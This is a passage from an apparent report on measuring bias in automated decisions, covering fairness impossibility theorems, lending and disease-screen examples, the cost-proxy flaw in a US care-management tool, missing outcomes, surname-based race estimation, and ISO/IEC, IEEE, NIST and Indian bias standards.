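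A dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, prompted Chouldechova's paper. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score had equal precision for both groups. Using data on 6,150 defendants, Chouldechova showed that both findings were correct and that the first followed from the second. In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. At those base rates, equal precision and equal false negative rates would by themselves make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

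Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar theorem about scores. They considered three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. People for whom the predicted outcome is true have the same average score in both groups.
3. People for whom it is false also have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three measures only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Within each group, a calibrated score must average to the base rate p, the share of people who would repay. If x is the average score of people who would repay and y the average for people who would default, then p = p·x + (1−p)·y, which rearranges to p/(1−p) = y/(1−x). Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same p, unless the score is always right, in which case x is 1, y is 0 and the first equation holds for any p.

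The lender's scores are calibrated, so with unequal base rates they must break at least one of the other two conditions, and they break both. Applicants who would repay have similar average scores, 0.85 in group A and 0.82 in group B, but those who would default average 0.60 in A and 0.18 in B.

Demographic parity conflicts with the other measures too. The selection rate equals p × TPR + (1−p) × FPR. If the lender met equalised odds, the selection rates of A and B would differ by 0.3 × (TPR − FPR), where 0.3 is the gap in base rates. They could be equal only if the lender approved defaulters as often as repayers, which would make the model useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves more generally that when base rates differ, any two of demographic parity for scores, equalised odds and calibration conflict unless the scores are useless or perfect. The paper also notes that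 researchers on educational and employment tests found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Whether fairness is impossible

These theorems show that no decision system can be fair only if a fair system has to meet every measure at once, and there is little reason to think it does. The measures reflect complaints by different people, and a complaint can be accurate without showing that the system is unfair. A person in group A who received a loan they could not repay and a person in group B who wanted one on the same terms cannot both get what they want. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

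Kleinberg and his co-authors conclude more modestly that, outside the special cases, someone can always reasonably accuse a set of risk scores of bias. They add that this is equally true when people assign the scores. Going back to loan officers or unaided doctors would not avoid the problem, though it might make it harder to see.

A lender also can't use the theorems to excuse whatever disparities it has. Smola and Smola calculate the minimum disparity that the base rates force. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, which measures how well the model tells repayers from defaulters. With group B's rates, this minimum is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. The lender's actual total is 0.60, made up of a 30-point gap in selection rates and a 30-point gap in false positive rates.

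The lender could reach the minimum with a model that approved only 10% of defaulters in A, as it already does in B, and kept everything else the same. That model would approve 74% of A and 50% of B, and would meet equalised odds. Whether such a model exists depends on the available data, but a lender that claims its disparities are mathematically unavoidable should have to show that it looked for one.

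A lender that passes every fairness test on a list hasn't proved that it is fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* shows that, for any finite list of criteria, the lender will fail some further criterion if the groups' data differ at all.

Hardt and his co-authors make a related point with two imaginary scores. One uses a trait such as the languages an applicant speaks at home, which helps to predict repayment only because it indicates the applicant's race. The other uses wealth, which affects repayment directly and also differs by race. Most people would object more to the first. Yet the two scores can have the same statistical relationship with race and repayment, so none of the six measures could distinguish them, and a tester would have to examine what the model uses and why.

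The theorems also take the base rates as given, but recorded base rates can be wrong or reflect earlier discrimination. They can also change, because people respond to the rules they face. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models this response and proves that a suitable rule can then equalize error rates and precision at the same time, even when the two groups face different costs. A lender would still need evidence that its own customers behave as the model assumes.

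Editing the data to make the base rates match is riskier. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data appeared to reach parity on the usual measures. When the researchers checked against data from audit studies, which test how employers respond to comparable applicants, they still found a disparity of about 10%.

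### How severe the conflict is in practice

The theorems rule out exact equality, but few regulators or companies would insist on that. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) reports many combinations in which precision, false positive rates and false negative rates each differed between groups by no more than five percentage points, as long as the base rates differed by no more than about ten points. In some cases the base rates could differ by 20 points.

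The loan example is harder because the base rates are 30 points apart. If precision and true positive rates may each differ by five points between groups, centred on 90%, the lender can narrow the gap in false positive rates from 30 points to about 15 at best, which is still three times the five-point tolerance. If the base rates were 80% and 70%, the same leeway could close the gap completely.

Bell and his co-authors also looked for solutions in five real datasets, using 32 combinations of a predicted outcome and a characteristic such as sex. Only three combinations had no solution. In data on 30,000 bank customers in Taiwan, 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, and the three measures could agree however many customers the bank selected. In data on 520 patients in Bangladesh, 90% of women and 45% of men had diabetes, and the measures could agree only if the screen selected between 5%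 and 10% of patients, which would miss most of the cases.

These results are encouraging but limited, because the researchers used the known outcomes to search for a group of people whose selection would satisfy all the measures. A real model has to choose before the outcomes are known. The study therefore shows that a fair selection is often mathematically possible, but not how to build a model that finds it.

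Other studies estimate what it costs to enforce a single measure. Hardt and his co-authors used a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups, and assumed a lender that profits when at least 82% of borrowers avoid default. They compared each rule with the most profitable set of cut-offs:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for every race | 99.3% |
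| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The shared cut-off cost the lender almost nothing, but Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian applicants who would have repaid. The other three rules use different cut-offs for different races, which in US lending could lead to a claim of disparate treatment. Equalised odds was expensive because the lender had to classify every group as inaccurately as the group whose repayment it was worst at predicting.

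Smola and Smola found the same pattern in data on income and reoffending. Equalised odds did not make predictions worse for the group that was harder to predict, and the loss came entirely from lower accuracy for the other group. In a study of online advertising, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that when base rates differed, equality of opportunity caused little loss and barely affected the other measures, while demographic parity greatly reduced predictive parity.

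A small loss of accuracy can hide a large change for the people affected. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) developed a way to turn calibrated scores into decisions with equal precision between groups. They tested it on FICO scores, which many US lenders use. With the most accurate cut-off, 91% of approved White applicants and 79% of approved Black applicants would have repaid. Their method raised the figure for Black applicants to 91%, while overall accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%.

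But the share of refused Black applicants who would have repaid rose from 13% to 23%, and together the figures imply that fewer Black applicants got loans. Equal precision might satisfy an investor who buys the loans, but it would be a poor way to help the applicants. The method also decides some White applicants' cases at random, so two people with the same score can receive different decisions.

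### Choosing a measure for a loan and for a disease screen

A system usually cannot satisfy every fairness measure, so it makes sense for a tester to start with the error that does more harm. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends equality of opportunity where false negatives are the greater concern. In lending, a false negative is a creditworthy applicant who is refused a loan and who bears most of the harm.

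Equality of opportunity also gives the lender an incentive to collect better data. If its model is bad at recognising good borrowers in a small group, the lender has to approve more people from that group to reach the required rate. More of them will default, causing losses that better data could reduce. Without the requirement, the lender could refuse most of the group.

The argument is weaker when default does serious harm to the borrower. Someone who defaults on a mortgage may lose their home, and a lender that relaxes its cut-off for one group exposes more of that group to this risk, which is a reason to watch both errors. *Decomposing Discrimination* reports that in 2022 Kozodoi and colleagues recommended equal error rates for credit scoring because the two errors have different costs. *The more the merrier* (2025) makes the same recommendation and rejects demographic parity partly because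 default hurts the client more than the bank. Unequal costs are a good reason to report the two error rates separately, but they do not show that both must be equal between groups. A lender may reasonably accept a larger gap in the less harmful error.

A lender can also meet equalised odds in a way that helps nobody. If the lender in the example lent to another 150 people in B who would default, it would meet the measure by approving 40% of defaulters in both groups, but only 69% of its borrowers in B would repay. Equality of opportunity is therefore the better main test for an ordinary personal loan, with the approval rate of likely defaulters reported beside it. The ratio of selection rates is still worth calculating, because a low ratio is a reason to ask whether the lender's requirements are justified and its repayment data are sound.

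The balance of harms is usually clearer in a disease screen. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 patients, and 5% of A and 1% of B have the disease. The screen catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients in both groups, so it meets equalised odds. In A it flags 450 patients with the disease and 950 without it, so 32% of flagged patients have the disease. In B it flags 90 with the disease and 990 without it, so only 8% do.

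This screen would fail a rule that required equal precision. To reach 32% precision in group B while still catching 90% of cases, it could wrongly flag only about 2% of healthy patients, which would take a much better test. Raising the cut-off for group B would be easier, but the screen would then miss more cases there. If a missed case can be fatal and a false alarm leads only to a second test, the share of cases caught should come first and the false alarm rate second.

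The low precision in B still matters to the doctor who explains the result, since a flagged patient in B is far less likely to be ill than one in A. If the tool reports a probability, that probability needs to be calibrated. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper on medical prognosis, warns that a model may achieve equal error rates only by overstating or understating the risk for one group. Such an error might be tolerable when the next step is another scan, but it would be dangerous when a patient is using the number to decide whether to have surgery.

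## The predicted quantity, the test data and group membership

Nearly every measure in the previous section starts from a table that counts outcomes by group. To fill it in, a tester needs an outcome that matches the purpose of the decision, a record of that outcome for everyone, and the group each person belongs to. The made-up lender had all three. Real testers often lack at least one, and the results don't show the problem, because the same calculations can be done with the wrong numbers.

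### When spending stands in for need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used example in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

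A large academic hospital gave the researchers the tool's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. Outsiders rarely get such access. The main sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as White. The tool took a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, and produced a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

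Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At equal scores, they also had worse blood pressure readings, and laboratory tests showed worse diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

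The bias arose because the developer had trained the tool to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next year, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a tool that predicted spending accurately would, on average, rank Black patients below equally ill White patients.

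The tool passed a calibration test for spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A tool can pass this test and still give the same score to patients who are not equally ill. Suppose a health system spends $3,000 per illness on patients in group A and $2,400 in group B, and a tool predicts spending perfectly. A patient in A with four illnesses and a patient in B with five both cost $12,000, so they get the same score. The score is perfectly calibrated for cost, yet at every score the patients in B have 25% more illnesses. Improving the tool's accuracy could not fix this, because it already predicts spending without error.

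The same problem affects five of the six fairness measures in the previous section, because all but demographic parity use the outcome Y. If Y is spending when it should be illness, those five measures can all be equal across groups while the tool systematically passes over sicker people in one group.

The researchers then changed the target. They trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, again without race, and compared the patients whom each model placed above the 97th percentile:

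| What the model predicted | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The model became better at finding sick patients, which was the programme's purpose, though worse at finding expensive ones. When the researchers told the manufacturer about their findings, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

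There were reasons to predict cost. Care-management programmes are partly meant to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Illness counts are also imperfect because they include only conditions that a doctor has recorded. Black patients in the sample were sicker than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9), so the real gap in health may have been wider than the measured one. Health systems also assume that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care, which may not be true of someone whose illness no longer responds to treatment.

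Some programmes still select patients by predicted cost. UCLA's trial registration, *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients*, describes one that the university's health system began offering in December 2024. The programme is for the patients with the highest predicted costs in the system's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within US public insurance. The trial randomises patients on the waiting list, so it should show whether the programme helps those it enrols, but not whether equally ill patients with lower predicted costs would have gained more.

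### Outcomes that nobody records

A lender's target is usually less contentious, since repayment is close to what it cares about. But it sees repayment only from people it has approved. Here is the made-up lender from the previous section again, with only the information a real lender would have:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 720 | 450 |
| Approved and defaulted | 80 | 50 |
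| Refused, outcome unknown | 200 | 500 |

The lender can calculate that precision is 90% in both groups, but it cannot calculate the share of creditworthy applicants it approved, which is the quantity equality of opportunity compares. If none of the 500 people it refused in group B would have repaid, it approved every creditworthy applicant in that group. If all 500 would have repaid, it approved 450 out of 950, or 47%. The same reasoning gives a range of 78% to 100% for group A. The records are therefore consistent with a gap of 53 percentage points against B, a gap of 22 points against A, or no gap.

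A tester who ignores refused applicants will not measure what they intended to, however precise the result. In the lender's own data, everyone who repaid had been approved, so the approval rate among known repayers is necessarily 100% in both groups. Testing a replacement model on past borrowers has a similar flaw, because it leaves out the people whom the old model may have wrongly refused.

Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, techniques that assign outcomes to refused applicants. Kozodoi (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, describes a version in which a model learns from approved applicants, labels some refused ones as likely repayers or defaulters, and adds them to the training data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) explains the precautions this requires. The lender keeps only the labels predicted with high confidence and adds more defaulters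 than repayers. It then trains its scoring model with a different algorithm from the one used for labelling, to reduce the risk that the scoring model's bias grows with each round.

Reject inference works where refused applicants resemble approved ones. Suppose 100 of the 500 refused applicants in B have the same income, debts and credit history as a few people whom staff approved anyway, and 40% of those few repaid. The lender can reasonably guess that about 40 of the 100 would have repaid. This narrows the range for B only from 47–100% to 51–92%, because the lender has never lent to anyone like the other 400, so any figure for them is an extrapolation. Even the guess about the 100 fails if staff approved the similar applicants for a reason the data don't record, such as a reassuring phone call.

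This matters more for a fairness test than for building a model. If the old model underrated group B, labels inferred from its decisions may repeat the error, and a test that uses those labels will make the refusals look correct. Kozodoi recognised a similar circularity in comparisons between reject-inference methods and proposed a way to evaluate them without inferred labels. A lender that reports equality of opportunity should at least disclose how many of the outcomes in the calculation were observed rather than inferred.

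Lending to a random sample of people whom the lender would normally refuse produces real repayment outcomes. If the lender in the example made 50 such loans in group B and five borrowers repaid, it could estimate that it approves between about 80% and 96% of creditworthy applicants in B, a far narrower range than any inference gave. The other 45 borrowers would default, which would cost the lender money and may leave them worse off than a refusal would have. Smaller loans would reduce both harms, though people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one.

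Medical records have the same gap, because they include a diagnosis only if someone looked for the disease. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test 80 of them in group A but only 50 in group B. A screening tool flags 90% of the recorded cases in each group (72 and 45), so it passes a bias test based on hospital records. If it flags only half of the cases that doctors never tested, it catches 82 of the 100 cases in A but only 70 in B. Finding this difference would require testing a sample of people whether or not a doctor suspected the disease. The skin-cancer tool DERM is similarly hard to test, because patients it clears leave the urgent pathway and a cancer it missed may take months to enter the records.

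### Groups missing from the data

Some people are missing from the data altogether. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-developed guidance on this for health data, the 29 STANDING Together recommendations. More than 350 people in 58 countries contributed to them. Participants voted on draft items in three online rounds, and 26 people settled the final text at a two-day meeting in Birmingham in June 2023.

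Eighteen recommendations are for dataset creators, who should list the groups in the data and any known to be missing, and give the proportion of entries marked "unknown" or "other". They should explain how missing data differ between groups and how the collection process may have excluded people, for example by using questionnaires in only some languages. They should also point out measurements that are less accurate for some groups, such as those from pulse oximeters, which overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. Another item covers labels at high risk of bias, and its explanation mentions using health-care cost to estimate need.

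The other eleven are for those who build or evaluate tools with the data. Before testing, they should identify the groups that the tool might serve badly and check that the data represent the tool's intended population. They should then report performance for each group with a margin of uncertainty, and look for disparities in groups they had not identified beforehand.

These are process requirements, and they are voluntary unless a funder or regulator adopts them. Alderman and colleagues want them to prompt inquiry, not to serve as a checklist. A developer that cannot meet an item should document and explain the failure. The recommendations set no minimum number of patients and no maximum disparity. They also don't endorse statistical methods for equalising performance, because researchers are still debating whether those methods are valid.

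The lack of a minimum number is a weakness, because a dataset can mirror the population and still include too few people from a minority to test the tool on that group. If a tool catches around 90% of a group's cancers, a tester needs roughly 140 cancers from that group to estimate the share to within about five percentage points. If 6% of referrals are cancer, as in England's urgent skin pathway, that means about 2,300 patients from the group. In one of the studies of DERM, 1% of patients had black skin. At that proportion the whole dataset would need about 230,000 patients, and more in practice, since melanoma is rarer in dark skin. Collecting extra cases from the smaller group costs much less than enlarging the whole dataset.

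A single minimum sample size would not suit every test, because the size needed depends on how common the disease is and how large a disparity would matter. A standard could instead require the developer to state the smallest disparity its test could have detected in each group.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Even with complete outcomes, a tester needs to know who belongs to which group. The hospital in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues had asked its patients. US lenders generally may not ask about race, except for mortgages, because the rules against credit discrimination restrict the question itself. The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a surname and an address. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) set out its version in the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race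 and ethnicity* (2014). It works as follows:

1. Look up the applicant's surname in a census list of names that at least 100 people hold.
2. Read off the share of people with that name in each of six racial and ethnic categories. For Smith, 73% are non-Hispanic White.
3. Find the applicant's neighbourhood, or the ZIP code if the address is imprecise.
4. For each category, calculate what share of the group's adults nationwide live in that area.
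5. Combine the two sources with Bayes' theorem.

If r is the category, s the surname and g the area, the last step is:

P(r ∣ s, g) = P(r ∣ s) × P(g ∣ r) / the sum of the same product over all categories

In a simplified example with only two groups, 60% of people with an applicant's surname are White and 40% are Black. The applicant lives in an area with one in every 100,000 of the country's White adults and six in every 100,000 of its Black adults. Multiplying the surname shares by these rates gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 2.4 out of 3.0, or 80%, double the estimate from the surname alone.

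The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This is only roughly true, because relatives with the same surname often live near each other and broad racial categories combine groups whose surnames and locations differ. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to have a high income and live in the eastern United States. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) improves the estimates by adding voter files, which record the surnames found in each place.

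The census surname list also covers only about 90% of the population, and the CFPB dropped applicants whose names were not on it. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that rarer surnames disproportionately belong to minorities, so the people missing from the list are not a random sample.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) checked a version that also uses first names against 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. That version classified 81% of them correctly, but it labelled 140,072 of 433,825 Black voters (32%) as White and correctly classified only 13% of voters in the "Others" category.

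Errors on this scale distort a measured disparity, and the direction of the distortion depends on who is mislabelled. In the simplest case, the errors are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a lender approves 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants, and the method mistakes one group for the other as often as it did in North Carolina. About 23% of the people it labels Black are then White, and 11% of those it labels White are Black. The lender would measure approval rates of about 77.8% and 64.5%, a gap of about 13 points instead of 20.

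In practice, the labelling errors are related to the outcome. Black people who live in mostly White areas are more likely to be mislabelled, and they may also be better off than other Black people. Leaving them out makes the group labelled Black look poorer, which can inflate the measured gap. Xin and colleagues matched the voters with average car insurance prices for their ZIP code, age and sex. Prices were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. Random mislabelling would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but the estimated labels raised it to $3.42. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the measured gap shrank slightly. The prices were area averages for a standard driver, so the data probably exaggerate the effect of location compared with a test on individual premiums.

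In small-business lending, by contrast, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that BISG's errors reduced the measured racial gap in loan approvals by 43%. A lender could have passed a fairness test that it would have failed with accurate data.

Assigning each person to one category also makes the result depend on the probability threshold the tester chooses. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found that estimates from mortgage data were highly sensitive to this threshold. Testers can instead count an applicant with an 80% probability of being Black as 0.8 of a Black applicant. This uses more information, but it can hide discrimination. Suppose five Black and five White applicants share a surname and a neighbourhood, and a lender refuses every Black applicant and approves every White one. BISG gives each of the ten a 50% probability of being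 Black and a 50% probability of being White, so the weighted approval rate is 50% for both races and the measured gap is zero.

That case is extreme, but weighting understates the gap whenever one of two groups does worse at every combination of surname and address. McCartan and colleagues measured the effect using party registration in North Carolina, where the true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The usual BISG estimate was 24.1. Their own method, which assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place, gave 48.5. That assumption is plausible for party registration but less safe for a lender whose staff see applicants' names and may react to them.

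Marc Elliott, who helped develop BISG, contends that its purpose is to study large groups, not to guess the race of individuals, according to a report that Auto Finance News cited. BISG is still a reasonable way to decide where to look more closely, and insurance regulators in some US states are now considering similar uses. But a measured gap of four points should not count as a pass under a five-point limit when the method's error could be larger than that one-point difference.

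### Small and intersecting groups

Testing one characteristic at a time can miss a disparity even when the data are perfect. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups and approves these numbers:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60 | 80 | 70% |
| White applicants | 80 | 60 | 70% |
| All | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Tests by race and by sex can each find no gap even when Black women do much worse than Black men. Testing every combination of characteristics would reveal this, but the groups quickly become small. Five ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 2,000 applicants would give an average of 50 people per group. If about half of applicants get loans, chance alone could move the approval rate of a group that size by 14 percentage points in either direction. A tester who makes 40 comparisons at the usual 5% significance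 level should also expect about two false alarms, even if the lender treats everyone alike.

Estimating race makes it harder to test specific groups for bias. BISG uses six racial categories, which critics cited in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) consider too broad to show which groups face distinct disparities. The CFPB also estimated sex from first names, so a test of lending to Black women would combine the errors in both estimates. Most lenders could not use BISG to test their treatment of Native Americans or people of mixed race, because these groups are small and often mislabelled.

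STANDING Together's two-step approach is sensible here. The tester names a few combinations in advance, based on research and the experience of people affected, and treats disparities in any other combination as leads to investigate with fresh data. Pooling several years of decisions helps if the model has not changed much. If the numbers are still too small, providers should report the result as "unknown", and a standard should stop them from reporting it as "no disparity found".

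### What a document can reveal

A standard can require a provider to write things down far more easily than it can make new data appear. How much a document achieves varies between the failures:

| Failure | What a document can reveal | What it takes to measure the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predicted quantity | The target and the purpose of the decision, side by side | A second outcome closer to the purpose, such as illness |
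| Outcomes recorded selectively | How many outcomes are unknown in each group, and the range of possible results | Loans to some refused applicants, or tests on people whom doctors would not have tested |
| Groups missing or too small | Counts of people and cases in each group | More people from those groups |
| Race estimated with error | The method, the share of people dropped and the error rates found elsewhere | Self-reported race for at least a sample of applicants |

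The care-management tool is the most encouraging case. One line stating that it predicted spending in order to find patients with complex needs would have exposed the mismatch, and the hospital could have measured it with health records it already held. But the cost target was well known in the industry, and experts treated it as a sign of quality. Documentation therefore has to answer a specific question, such as which groups might have low spending for reasons other than good health, and someone has to read the answer.

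Documents also record only the problems that their writers know or suspect. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* observes that producers of health data cannot always remove the sources of bias, because the data reflect the clinics and studies they came from, but can describe those sources so that later users can judge the data. If a dataset has almost no dark-skinned patients, a description of this gap may stop a hospital from trusting a tool too much, but the hospital cannot learn from it how the tool performs on those patients.

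When outcomes or race are unknown, someone has to pay for the missing data or change the rules on collecting it. A standards body can ask a lender to publish the range of results consistent with its records, which costs almost nothing and would show how little evidence supports many fairness claims. It cannot make the lender ask applicants their race where the law forbids the question. The AI Act has moved European law towards allowing the use of such data by permitting the processing of sensitive data to detect and correct bias under certain conditions.

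## International standards and frameworks for managing bias

Most international standards on AI bias are process standards, which require an organisation to look for bias and record what it finds, but let the organisation decide how much bias is acceptable. Two other documents, one from India's telecoms ministry and one from IEEE, a professional body for engineers, describe how to test for bias. All of them are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory.

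### The ISO/IEC documents

ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 reference report, defines bias as a systematic difference in treatment. It traces unwanted bias to human thinking, data and engineering decisions. For example, a developer may notice only the results they expected, train a model on an unrepresentative sample, or choose inputs that disadvantage one group. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, counts 23 types of bias in the report. The report also describes several fairness measures, including demographic parity, equality of opportunity, predictive equality and equalised odds.

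ISO/IEC TR 24027 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a system could fail. It would also make a poor checklist, because no useful tool can satisfy all four of those measures when base rates differ between groups. The 2021 edition was still current in September 2025, when the Bureau of Indian Standards proposed adopting the ISO/IEC text unchanged.

ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (TS 12791, 2024) contains requirements for models that sort cases into categories or predict a number. These include most credit scores and diagnostic tools.

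Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that ranks patients for extra care. Under TS 12791, the hospital identifies the groups that bias could harm and documents where and on whom it will use the tool. The supplier must disclose anything that could affect bias, such as the sources of its data, and justify whatever it withholds. Where relevant, the documentation must also address whether the labels in the data are proxies for something that nobody can observe directly, as when medical spending stands in for illness.

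The most important clause for bias testing covers acceptance criteria, the conditions a system must meet before the organisation accepts it. Before it evaluates the system, the organisation must decide how many incorrect results it will tolerate. It must justify this decision in writing. Criteria for the system's outputs must be numerical. If accuracy differs between groups, the organisation must inform the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. ISO/IEC give a maximum false positive or false negative rate as an example but suggest no figure.

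This prevents an organisation from choosing its limit after seeing the results. The hospital could still accept a tool that misses 20% of cases in one group and 5% in another. It would have to explain the difference, and the stakeholders involved in the decision would have to say whether they were satisfied, but the clause would not require a smaller gap.

The final draft, which ISO/IEC put to a vote in June 2024, describes the tests in more detail. An organisation using it first checks the quality of the data for each at-risk group, then tests the model on data it was not trained on, and finally tests the whole system, including how people use it. The organisation chooses its own measures and records why. In one example, a credit model excludes sex as an input. The lender can still collect applicants' sex separately to test for bias, though most US lenders could not do the same for race.

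Because the draft has to cover every use, some of its advice does not hold for all of them. For instance, it suggests that raising a cut-off tends to give more people a positive outcome. That is true if a lender refuses applicants above a certain risk of default, but false if it approves applicants above a certain chance of repayment.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation controls its AI. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, note that the standard does not directly address fairness, although its processes can help an organisation deal with bias. A bank's certificate is therefore evidence that it manages AI risks in an organised way, but not that anyone has compared its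 approval rates for women and men.

### IEEE 7003 and the bias profile

IEEE (2025) published its process standard, IEEE 7003-2024, in January 2025 and offers the text free. It lists the standard as active, with no revision under way. The standard treats some bias as useful. For example, a lender wants its model to favour applicants who can afford the repayments. IEEE's working group calls this productive bias and contrasts it with harmful bias, which contributes to systemic inequality.

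For a lender, the process might run as follows:

1. The lender starts a bias profile, a record of its decisions about bias that it updates for as long as it uses the system. An early entry might state that the model should favour steady incomes and should not favour men.
2. It identifies the stakeholders, both those who influence the system and those whom the system affects. Refused applicants belong on the list even though they never become customers.
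3. It checks whether its data represent these people. If the data include few self-employed applicants, it records the gap and decides whether to collect more data or have staff assess those applications.
4. It assesses the risks and their impact, such as how much harm a wrongful refusal does compared with a loan that the borrower can't repay.
5. It evaluates the model's outputs against the profile. The standard includes criteria for choosing the validation data, the cases on which the lender checks the model.
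6. It keeps evaluating the system after launch, because its applicants and the economy will change.

The standard also covers the limits within which a developer has validated a system. If this lender moved into mortgages, its evidence from personal loans would not be enough. Another part covers users who misread outputs, for example by mistaking a correlation for a cause.

IEEE says the standard is meant to let creators "define, measure and communicate" how they use bias, so the creator decides which biases are productive. The student-loan company Earnest, for example, could have listed the average default rate at an applicant's college as a useful predictor. A bias profile would not necessarily have stopped it from using this input, but the company would have had to write down its reasons, and a compliance officer could have challenged them.

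### NIST's framework and its revision

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its main guidance on bias, Special Publication 1270, in March 2022. NIST distinguishes systemic bias, which comes from institutional practices such as redlining, from statistical and computational bias, which can come from an unrepresentative sample, and from human bias. Its main point is that correcting the data and the model solves only part of the problem. NIST also planned a project on testing for bias in realistic settings, starting with credit underwriting, and a free practice guide based on that work.

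NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A lender using it would assign responsibility for AI risks, identify the risks in its own setting, assess them and act on the results. Under Measure 2.11, the lender evaluates fairness and bias. It has to document the results but can choose its own measure and limit.

NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2026), an online guide, reported that no revised draft had appeared by April 2026, and in August NIST's website still described the new version as in progress. According to another guide, *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), the item on bias and fairness was still in the framework in March. The White House's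 instruction does not mention bias testing, so NIST could keep the item even if it removes much of the surrounding language. A contract that relies on the framework should specify version 1.0.

### Standards that specify a test

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), part of the communications ministry, published a standard in 2023 for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) describes its three steps. A questionnaire first classifies the risk of bias as high, medium or low. The organisation then chooses measures and thresholds that suit its use, and finally tests the system in various scenarios. The standard mainly covers data in tables and models that learn from labelled examples, so it would suit a credit model better than an image-based tool such as DERM.

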